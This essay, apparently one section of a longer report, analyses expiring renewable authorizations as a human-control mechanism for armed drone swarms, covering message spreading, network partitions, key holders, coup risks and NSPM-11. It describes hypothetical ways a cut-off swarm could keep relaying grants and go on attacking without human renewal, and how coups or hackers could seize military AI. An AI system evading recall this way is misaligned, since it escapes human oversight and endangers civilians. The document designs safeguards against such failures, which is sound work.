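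### Where the comparison breaks

A train driver's pedal is in the same cab as the controls that stop the train, so if its signal ends, the driver has probably let go. A drone's renewals travel by radio, so they may stop while the operator is still alert. The railway comparison therefore fits the operator and the ground station much better than the station and the weapon. Armies could use a vigilance device to control the longer grant that a person confirms every few minutes, but railway practice offers little guidance on the short grants that the station sends by radio.

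Railway engineers mainly have to guard against false signs of attention, because the drivers who wedged the pedals wanted to keep the train going and nobody is trying to make it stop. Weapon designers have to guard against false renewals too, but they also face an enemy who gains from blocking genuine ones.

The largest difference is what happens after the stop. Both railway devices depend on a safe stopped state, one that the machine can reach by itself and stay in without hurting anyone. A stationary train is usually safe because signals keep other trains away, and the usual result is a delay. A railway can therefore set a short time limit and accept some unnecessary stops.

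Under the EU rules, some locomotives brake automatically if the driver doesn't acknowledge a derailment alarm within about 10 seconds, but the driver must be able to override the braking. The reason isn't stated in the rules, though a driver might well want to get a burning train out of a tunnel before stopping.

Weapons have a safe stopped state less often than trains do. A ground robot with its gun disabled comes fairly close, although the enemy may capture it. A loitering munition can't stop in the air, and even if it reaches somewhere harmless, a patrol it was protecting may die. A missile-defence launcher has no safe stopped state while missiles are on their way.

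At a ground station, unlike in a cab with a lone driver, another trained operator can take over before the weapon has to stop. The EU rules require a train's vigilance system to make its detection of driver inactivity available to other equipment, such as the radio. A ground station could similarly alert a second operator as soon as the first missed a prompt. That operator might have time to look at the target and decide whether to renew with two minutes left on the longer grant, but could do little more than press the button with ten seconds left.

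## Getting orders through a partly connected swarm

An operator can stop a weapon only if the order reaches it. In a group whose members pass messages to one another, a drone that has lost contact with its operator may still receive the order from a neighbour. But a ridge or a jammer can split the group into parts that can't reach each other, which network engineers call a partition. A stop order or a renewal then reaches only some of the drones.

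Armies want drone swarms partly to reduce the number of people needed for each strike. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one FPV drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. If software divides the work among several drones, one operator can direct them all, but a single broken link may then cut off the whole group.

### CODE and OFFSET

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested groups like this in its CODE program (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). Engineers wrote software that would let existing drones work together under one person. DARPA's *CODE* describes a plan for the drones to keep assessing their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions, which a supervisor would approve or reject.

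In CODE's final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigershark drones flew over the Arizona desert alongside up to 14 simulated aircraft. Over four runs, the testers introduced simulated targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA (2019) reports that the group achieved its objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the drones could share information and respond together to new targets or threats.

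DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes an earlier three-week series of tests at the same range, with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones standing in for strike aircraft. The drones divided a commander's objectives among themselves and searched for targets, some of which appeared only during the flight. When communications failed, they kept what DARPA calls "mission plan intent" and carried on without live human direction. They were following the default of continuing and selecting new targets, though the enemy air defences were simulated.

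The tests are good evidence that a small group can coordinate with very little communication, but they provide much less evidence about command. DARPA's announcements give no success rates and don't describe a supervisor trying to call off an attack with only some of the drones in contact. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA planned to use, so the planned aircraft would fly about ten times as far while an order was on its way.

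DARPA's OFFSET program (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 flying and driving robots for use in cities. It began in 2017 and held six field experiments. More than 100 drones and robots took part in the last one, at Fort Campbell in late 2021, according to Overt Defense's *DARPA Runs Final Test for OFFSET Program Drone Swarm* (2021). DARPA's account of the third experiment, *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020), notes that cities can constrain communications. Even without jamming, a swarm in a city may split because some of its members have gone around a corner.

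### Swarms since 2025

Many groups that people now call swarms are small or depend heavily on an operator. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes a system that front-line units already use to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each one in the final minutes. The ministry attributes the drones' resistance to jamming to secure communications, so this group still needs a communications link.

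Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a Ukrainian analysis from August, distinguishes a swarm from a salvo by whether the drones exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behavior as a group. By that test, neither Russia nor Ukraine yet uses swarms at scale. Drones in a salvo that don't communicate with each other can't relay a stop order.

The boldest claims come from China. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes engineers at the state electronics company CETC, who say that one person can control their swarm of 96 drones and that "even with zero signal" the drones know how to complete the mission together. *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reports that in January 2026 state television showed a military university's test in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. A researcher told the broadcaster that the drones could still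 plan routes and search an area under interference, according to DroneXL (2026). If these claims are true, the drones continue when cut off. In the statements quoted, the engineers don't say whether anyone could then stop them.

Auterion, the American guidance company, has published smaller tests. In January 2026 one operator in Florida used three of the company's drones, armed with live warheads, to destroy three targets, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. Janes reports a demonstration with ten drones in Munich in December 2025 and one with 20 in Hawaii in November 2025.

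The best-documented combat use involves software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, described in a Wall Street Journal report that Cherevko (2025) summarises in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. Units usually fly three drones together and have flown up to eight, and tests have used up to 25. The operator sets a search area and orders the drones to attack once they locate the target. One drone scouts, and the others determine when to drop their bombs. They coordinate over short distances, which makes their links harder to jam.

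Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They develop such systems themselves, and they don't say how many of the missions involved several drones or how often a group split.

### How an order spreads

Suppose an operator can reach only one drone in a swarm of 200 and wants all of them to stop. In a simple method that computer scientists call rumor spreading, each drone that has the order passes it to one other randomly chosen drone every round. This needs no planned routes, and after the first few rounds the loss of any one drone makes little difference.

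At first the number of drones with the order roughly doubles every round, because nearly every message goes to a drone that doesn't have it yet. Doubling from 1 to *n* takes log₂ *n* rounds. Later, most messages go to drones that already have the order. Once nearly all *n* drones are sending, the chance that every one of them misses a particular drone is about (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or 37%. Each round therefore leaves about 37% of the remaining drones without the order, and reaching the last of them takes about ln *n* more rounds. The total is about

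log₂ *n* + ln *n*

For 200 drones this is 7.6 + 5.3, or about 13 rounds. The table shows roughly how the order spreads.

| After round | Drones with the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 7 | 86 |
| 10 | 182 |
| 13 | 199 |

Doerr and Kostrygin (2023), in *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited*, show that the formula gives the average time to within a constant number of rounds. They also give a version for unreliable links. If each message arrives with probability *p*, independently of the others, the order takes about

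log₁₊ₚ *n* + (1/*p*) × ln *n*

rounds. With half the messages lost, 200 drones need about 24. If a round takes one second, a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 650 metres while the order spreads over a perfect network and 1.2 kilometres while it spreads over the poor one.

The drones can also check with each other for new orders. In each round, every drone contacts another at random, and if either has the order, both end up with it. By Doerr and Kostrygin's formulas, this takes about 7 rounds for 200 drones, or 12 if half the messages are lost. But every drone has to keep transmitting even when there is no order to pass on, which makes the swarm easier to locate.

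Random spreading also uses a lot of radio capacity. *Simple and Optimal Randomized Fault-Tolerant Rumor Spreading* (2012) points out that in the basic method the senders can't tell when to stop sending. In the example, the swarm sends more than 1,000 messages in 13 rounds to inform 199 drones. If the ground station issued a renewal every ten seconds, the drones would send about 100 messages a second just to pass the renewals on. That may be too many for a small radio network that also carries target data. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Designers would therefore want stop orders to go ahead of other traffic.

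### When the group splits

All these figures are for a swarm in which every drone can reach every other. If a ridge separates 80 of the drones from the other 120, and the operator can reach only the larger group, the order spreads through the 120 in about 12 rounds if they message only each other. If they keep picking recipients from the full list of 200, about 40% of their messages are wasted on drones behind the ridge, and the order takes about 18 rounds to spread.

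Repeating the order makes up for messages lost at random, but the 80 drones behind the ridge never receive it, however long the others keep sending, because no communication path connects the two groups.

A single drone that climbs high enough to reach both sides can reconnect them. Once one of the 80 has the order, the rest receive it in about 11 rounds. An army could keep a relay drone above the swarm to do this.

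### Why silence leaves the commander guessing

The two generals problem from computer science shows why confirmations don't fully solve this. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch the messenger.

General A sends the message "attack at dawn". General B receives it, but A doesn't know that, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A might not attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990) explain in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. First B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, and so on. Guaranteeing a simultaneous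 attack would require all these levels at once.

A short proof by contradiction also shows that no plan can guarantee a joint attack after a fixed number of messages. Suppose one could, and take the plan that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* adds that the generals can't be certain even if every messenger gets through.

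A commander who receives a signed confirmation from a drone knows that it has the order, but a drone that stays silent may or may not have received it. Suppose 90% of messages arrive in each direction. If the commander sends a stop order to 200 drones, about 180 receive it and the commander receives about 162 confirmations. Of the 38 silent drones, about 18 have stopped and 20 have not, and the commander can't tell which.

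Sending the order three times cuts the chance that a particular drone misses it to one in 1,000, if the losses are independent. In a swarm of 200, there is still an 18% chance that at least one drone misses all three copies. Jamming makes this worse because it tends to block all three copies.

### What expiry adds

With an expiring authorization, the commander doesn't need to know which drones received the stop order, only how long to wait. In the earlier ceasefire example, with one-minute grants and 20-second flights, the wait is about 80 seconds, whether the order reached 199 drones or none.

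A theorem by Halpern and Moses helps to explain why an expiry rule works when confirmations don't. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* states that where delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. An expiry rule that every drone carries from launch fits this exception, so the commander can rely on it during jamming.

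Stop orders are still worth sending because they work faster than waiting for grants to expire. In the split swarm, with one-second rounds, the 120 drones in contact all have the order after about 12 seconds. The other 80 drones may go on attacking until their last grant expires. A commander who wants to send a patrol into the area has to wait the full 80 seconds, unless all 200 drones confirm sooner.

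### Renewals that travel from drone to drone

Drones can relay renewals as well as stop orders, which keeps a drone authorized when only its neighbours are in contact with the commander. But a careless design lets a cut-off group keep itself authorized. Suppose each drone counts a fresh minute from the moment it receives a relayed grant:

1. At 12:00:00 the commander issues a one-minute grant, and drone A receives it. A jammer then cuts off drones A and B.
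2. At 12:00:50 drone A relays the grant to drone B, which treats it as valid until 12:01:50.
3. At 12:01:40 drone B relays it back to drone A, which treats it as valid until 12:02:40.
4. The two drones go on like this until their batteries run out.

No person has renewed anything since noon, and the commander, who has waited 80 seconds, believes that both drones have stopped.

To prevent this, every copy of a grant has to keep the commander's original issue time and signature. A drone can then pass the grant on but can't extend it, and all the copies expire at 12:01:00. Another reason to keep the signing key off the drones is that they could use it to issue new grants to each other.

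The time a grant spends being relayed then counts against its one-minute limit. With one-second rounds, the last of 200 drones to receive a grant has about 47 seconds left to use it, or about 36 if half the messages are lost. If each round takes five seconds, the 13 rounds needed to reach every drone take 65 seconds, and the grant expires before the last drones receive it. A large swarm with slow radios therefore needs longer grants, or more drones in direct contact with the ground station.

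Old grants are a related hazard. In the earlier example, an enemy retransmitted grant 41 after the commander had replaced it with the narrower grant 42, but the drones in a swarm can spread an old grant themselves. Suppose the 120 drones in contact receive grant 42, and the 80 behind the ridge still have grant 41. When the two groups meet, both grants start to circulate. If each drone keeps and passes on only the grant with the higher sequence number, grant 42 replaces grant 41 throughout the swarm.

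Sequence numbers fail if two ground stations issue different orders with the same number. This could happen if a backup station takes over one part of the swarm while the main station still controls the other. Until a person resolves the conflict, the cautious rule is for the drones to attack only what both orders allow.

Each drone also has to run the check itself. CSIS argues that the US definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones. That would bring the software under review, but stopping it isn't enough to stop an attack. If the software runs on one drone or on the ground, a stop order may reach it after it has assigned a target to a drone that has since lost contact.

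### When only part of the swarm stops

A stop order that reaches only half of a swarm can be worse than one that reaches all of it or none of it. Suppose a warship can shoot down 20 drones in one attack. If 40 attack, 20 get through. If half of the 40 receive a stop order on the way, the ship shoots down all the others. The army has then lost 20 drones and hit nothing, but it has still attacked the enemy. If the commander sent the order because of a ceasefire, the partial attack breaks the ceasefire.

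The result also depends on which drones stop. In the Swarmer attacks that Cherevko describes, one drone scouts and the others drop the bombs. Little harm follows if only the bombers stop, but if only the scout stops, the bombers may attack a place that is no longer on camera. A designer could make the bombers' permission depend on a recent message from the scout, so that they stop when it does.

Drones that stop can also get in the way of drones that are still moving. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another ran into it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. This wasn't a test of lost links, but the same kind of collision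 could happen in a swarm if only some members had received a stop order.

Two months earlier, more than a dozen drone boats had failed to follow their instructions and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Anduril, whose software the boats used, replied that such reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. Neither case involved airborne drones, which would each need a separate height or place to wait if they stopped by default.

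No design can guarantee that a swarm attacks together or not at all. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the theorem for the two generals: any plan that guarantees neither will attack alone also guarantees that neither ever attacks. Designers can still make it less likely that only some of the drones stop. A stop order could take effect at a set time, such as 12:05:00. This gives the order time to spread, and every drone that has received it by then stops at the same moment. The delay is acceptable for a planned ceasefire, but not when the drones must stop immediately because a bus has just pulled up beside the target.

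### Three rules for a split group

Designers have to choose in advance what a swarm does when it splits. The table compares three rules for the swarm of 200, but this time the commander can reach only the smaller part.

| Rule | The 120 drones out of contact | The 80 drones in contact |
|---|---|---|
| All stop | Stop once they detect the split | Stop once they detect the split |
| The larger part continues | Continue, and nobody can recall them | Stop, although the commander can direct them |
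| Each follows its last valid grant | Stop within a minute | Continue as long as the commander renews |

The "all stop" rule avoids a partial attack if every drone detects the split at about the same time, but a large swarm would rarely be allowed to attack under it. If each of 200 drones has a 1% chance of being out of contact at any moment, independently of the others, all of them are in contact only 13% of the time. An enemy could also stop the other 199 drones by jamming one.

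Databases often use the second rule. If a network splits, only a part with more than half of the computers may keep changing the data. Two parts can't both have more than half, so they can't make conflicting changes. The rule works well for databases because the computers themselves have to agree. A swarm needs its commander's approval instead, so a group of 120 drones without a commander has no more authority to act than a group of 80.

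The majority rule also fails when drones are destroyed. A drone can't tell from silence whether a neighbour has crashed or is behind a ridge. If the enemy shoots down 101 of the 200, the other 99 can never form a majority, even if the commander can reach all of them. If the drones instead count only the neighbours they can still reach, every part of a split swarm will count as a majority.

Under the third rule, each drone checks its own grant, so the drones don't have to vote or even detect the split. Drones that hold copies of the same grant all lose permission at the same time, to within the error of their clocks. The rule alone doesn't prevent a partial attack, but it lets the commander limit one. If 80 drones drop out just after the noon renewal, they lose permission at 12:01:00. If the commander notices at 12:00:20 and stops renewing the rest, the whole swarm will stop by about 12:01:20,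 apart from munitions already released.

I think the third rule is best for most attacks, because it is the only one that ties permission to a person's decision. It could also borrow from the other two by having each grant require a minimum number of drones in contact with one another, say 30 against the warship that can shoot down 20. A smaller group would then hold fire even with a valid grant, instead of making an attack bound to fail.

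An army could test all three rules fairly cheaply the way DARPA tested CODE, with a few real drones and many simulated ones. The testers would split the group at known times, send a stop order to one part and record the permission state of every drone. They should also let the parts rejoin while old orders are still circulating, since one of those orders could cause a drone that has correctly stopped to start attacking again.

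## Who holds the power to renew

If each drone follows its last valid grant, its permission to attack depends on whoever signs the grants. The signer could be the operator, a field commander, the national headquarters, civilian leaders, several officials together or the company that supplied the system. An army has to decide whose failure to renew a grant should disarm its weapons. The power to withhold renewal could stop a coup, but it could also disarm a country in the middle of a war.

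### Six possible holders

The people who could renew a weapon's authority know different things. An operator can see whether a bus has stopped beside the target. A field commander knows where friendly patrols are, a headquarters knows whether the operation is still going ahead, and civilian leaders know whether they have agreed to a ceasefire. Even if a president renewed a drone's permission every minute, the renewals would not confirm anything about the target.

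Distant holders also need longer grants, because their messages pass through more equipment and it takes longer to replace them if they die. Suppose a holder sends a renewal at intervals of *R*, and it can take up to *D* to restore contact or find a successor. To keep weapons from stopping by accident, each grant has to last at least

*R* + *D*

An operator who renews every 10 seconds and allows 50 seconds for interruptions needs one-minute grants. Civilian leaders who renew once a day, and might need two days to settle who is in charge after an attack, need three-day grants. The lengths in the table are invented, but each is the renewal interval plus the time allowed for interruptions.

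| Holder | Length of grant | If an enemy captures the key | If the holder dies or loses contact | If the holder refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 minute | A few drones stay authorized | Those drones stop within a minute | One attack stops |
| Field commander | 1 hour | A unit's drones stay authorized | The unit stops within an hour unless a deputy takes over | A local operation stops |
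| National headquarters | 1 day | The whole force is at risk | The force stops within a day | Generals can end a campaign, even against the government's wishes |
| Civilian leaders | 3 days | The whole force is at risk | The force stops within three days unless a successor takes over | Elected leaders can end a war |
| Any two of three officials | 3 days | One key is useless alone | One death changes nothing | One refusal changes nothing, but two can disarm the force |
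| Supplier | Set by contract | Every customer is at risk | Bankruptcy or a long outage can disarm customers | A company can veto a government's war |

The quorum in the fifth row is a compromise between two dangers. Suppose each of three officials is reachable 95% of the time when a renewal is due, and each has a 1% chance of losing a key to thieves in a given year. If these events are independent, the results are:

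| Signatures needed | Chance that a renewal succeeds | Chance that thieves get enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| All three | 86% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two signatures reduces reliability very little and makes theft about a hundred times less likely to succeed. But the risks to the three officials are not independent if they all work in one building, where a single missile could kill them, or if one president appointed them all and can dismiss them.

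### A day, an hour and a minute

An army can divide the power to renew among several holders. It can require a 24-hour grant from headquarters, a one-hour grant from the field commander and a one-minute grant from the operator, with no grant outlasting the one above it. In this example, headquarters sends a new grant at 06:00 and 18:00, and the commander sends one every 30 minutes.

1. At 14:00 the commander signs a grant that lasts until 15:00.
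2. At 14:20 a rocket kills the commander. The operators can keep renewing until 15:00, so a deputy whom headquarters has already approved has 40 minutes to take over. The deputy does so.
3. At 15:10 a jammer cuts off one drone. It loses permission to attack by 15:11, and the others carry on.
4. At 17:00 a missile destroys the headquarters. The grant it sent at 06:00 is good until 06:00 the next day, so the force can fight for another 13 hours while a reserve headquarters takes over.

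The upper layers add little radio traffic. A drone that takes off at 14:10 for a 40-minute flight can receive the daily and hourly grants before takeoff, because both will outlast the flight. Only the operator's renewals have to reach it in the air.

The drone has to check all three signatures itself. If the ground station checked the commander's and headquarters' signatures for it, anyone who seized the station could alter its software and keep renewing the drone's authority without their approval.

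### Renewal as a check on coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that military robots could remove an old protection against tyranny, which is that even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse. Machines that fully replace soldiers could obey one person. They therefore recommend that no individual should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that orders should pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto.

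Forethought applies this to orders and doesn't propose grants of authority that expire. Expiry would extend the idea to keeping a force in action. A general who seized a drone base would need the other signatories to renew the drones' authority the next day, much as the leader of a human army needs soldiers to keep obeying.

Requiring signatures also avoids a problem the paper raises with training military AI to refuse illegal orders. In a constitutional crisis, each side claims the law is on its side, and a coup leader could use AI to write justifications that persuade the machines. A drone that checks signatures doesn't have to judge who is right. But signatures don't protect against a president who holds the only key, so the scheme needs a quorum drawn from more than one institution. The scheme also fails if officials sign every renewal out of habit, as drowsy train drivers respond to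 alertness prompts.

The scenarios in the paper involve AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can do everything a soldier does. Today's attack drones are far less capable, but a few hundred of them could still help rebels keep loyal troops out of a capital. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

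A more immediate problem is that a coup can succeed before the daily grant expires. If rebels seize a drone base at 07:00 in the example above, they may be able to use the drones until 06:00 the next day. Headquarters could send a stop order, but the rebels control the ground station and can switch off its radio. Only a grant much shorter than a day would help.

### Why the keys are worth attacking

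Shortening the highest-level authorization makes the headquarters a better target. If the authorization lasted one hour, an enemy could disarm every automated weapon in the country by killing or cutting off the people who sign it and keeping their successors out of contact for that hour. Eisenhower guarded against this kind of attack by giving nuclear commanders advance authority to act if they were cut off. An expiring authorization instead requires successors in other places with their own keys.

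The length of the grant determines both how long rebels can use captured drones and how long a loyal army can fight without its leaders. If a coup takes half a day and replacing the leadership takes two days, a grant short enough to stop the coup will expire before the new leaders can renew it.

Setting different limits for different areas might help. Drones at a distant front could have authority that lasts three days, while any attack inside the capital would need approval given by several officials within the past hour. But an invader may reach the capital too, as Russian forces nearly did in Kyiv in 2022, and the defenders would then face the strictest rule at the worst time.

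The people who hold the renewal keys could also abuse them, in ways that would not be possible if the force's authority never expired. Officials who can let the country's defences lapse could threaten to do so unless the government meets their demands. If they can also choose which units to renew, they can disarm those loyal to the government and keep their own armed.

Hackers could do this from outside the government. Forethought describes an attacker who takes over many military systems at once by disabling some and seizing others. It warns that shared software could leave most of them open to the same few flaws. A renewal system would give such an attacker a central place from which to disable weapons. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats such hacking as a nearer-term threat since the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic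 model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself.

On balance, the civilian-control argument is strongest for large automated forces stationed at home in peacetime, when a false lapse does little harm and a coup is the main danger. It is weakest for forces already fighting an enemy who can strike the capital. A government could grant authority for short periods in peacetime and longer ones during such a war, but a leader planning a coup would then have a reason to declare an emergency.

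### What NSPM-11 forbids

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 largely rules out giving the supplier the power to renew, at least for AI systems that American forces depend on. The White House told agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" has the capability to prevent the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Because the rule is about capability, a drone maker's promise never to let a grant lapse wouldn't be enough if the maker held the key. A software licence that switched off the drone when it expired would probably be unacceptable too.

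It isn't clear whether the memorandum's words about approval apply to disabling a system or only to modifying it. If they apply to both, the government could agree to let a company hold a key. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies them to both and extends the rule to any entity, "commercial or otherwise", but it only summarizes the memorandum.

Neither text rules out authority that expires unless the government renews it. A president or field commander is neither a company nor an adversary, and the government can approve its own design. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which fits grants of authority that pass from headquarters to commander to operator. Judges and legislators are outside that chain, so a renewal quorum that included them would probably need a new law.

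An adversary with a jammer could prevent a weapon's use by blocking the renewal of its authority, but a jammer can do the same to any drone that needs its operator. Rejecting expiry for this reason would also mean rejecting many drones already in service.

The policy's practical effect will depend on contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Lawyers at the firm Crowell & Moring expect agencies to turn the policy into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Nand Mulchandani, a former CIA chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense that "it depends on the contract you write".

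The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that, under the rule, a company can't withdraw a deployed model by itself even if it has safety concerns. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government to stop using the system.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic is about whether a supplier has this kind of power without holding a key. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the justification, had earlier worried about a scenario in which a model learns during a mission what its users are trying to do "and it stops working", according to Defense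 One (2026).

Two federal courts have since reached different results under different laws. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its models in deployed national security systems and has no technical means of enforcing its usage limits. In August that court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

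In September a Washington appeals court upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic had said it has no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required deceptive or subversive acts, not the open enforcement of restrictions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one.

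The majority's point about new versions also applies to weapons, because a company without a signing key could still use a software update to change when a drone attacks. An army can reduce that risk by owning the separate component that checks permission. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli suggests treating a supplier's autonomous system as a black box and governing only its authority to act.

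### Links and weapons from someone else

A company that carries renewals over its network can also stop weapons by keeping grants from arriving, though without a key it can't forge a grant or start an attack. In September 2022, Elon Musk reportedly ordered SpaceX staff to cut Starlink coverage near Beryslav during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the order. Surveillance drones lost their connection, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that a Ukrainian official blamed the loss of communications for a failed encirclement, though Ukraine later retook the town.

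An accident can have the same effect. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reports that a global outage in August 2025 left two dozen US Navy drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour. If the boats had been armed and their permission to attack had to be renewed over Starlink every minute, they would all have lost it within about a minute. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap network available everywhere outweigh this risk. The risk is easier to accept if a second network can carry the renewals, which are short messages that need far less capacity than video.

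NSPM-11 may not cover this kind of dependence. Its definition of the "AI technology stack" includes networking, but the rule against disabling applies to an "AI system", and a satellite link might not count as part of one.

Governments that export weapons might want to hold a renewal key themselves. After Islamic State fighters captured American tanks and other weapons in Iraq, Jonathan Zittrain proposed considering a way to disable such weapons remotely, in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. If a weapon's authorization expired unless renewed, the exporter could disable it after capture by not renewing, without having to contact it. Zittrain warned that the assurance of a kill switch could lead to more arms transfers, and that switches that are easy to circumvent would make matters worse.

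The buyer would also depend on the exporter's approval in every later war. The exporter could grant authority for a year at a time and let the buyer issue all the shorter grants, which would give the buyer time to find other weapons if the two governments fell out. A militia that captured a tank could use it only until the buyer's shorter grants ran out. If it also captured the buyer's keys for issuing those grants just after a yearly renewal, it could use the tank for almost a year.
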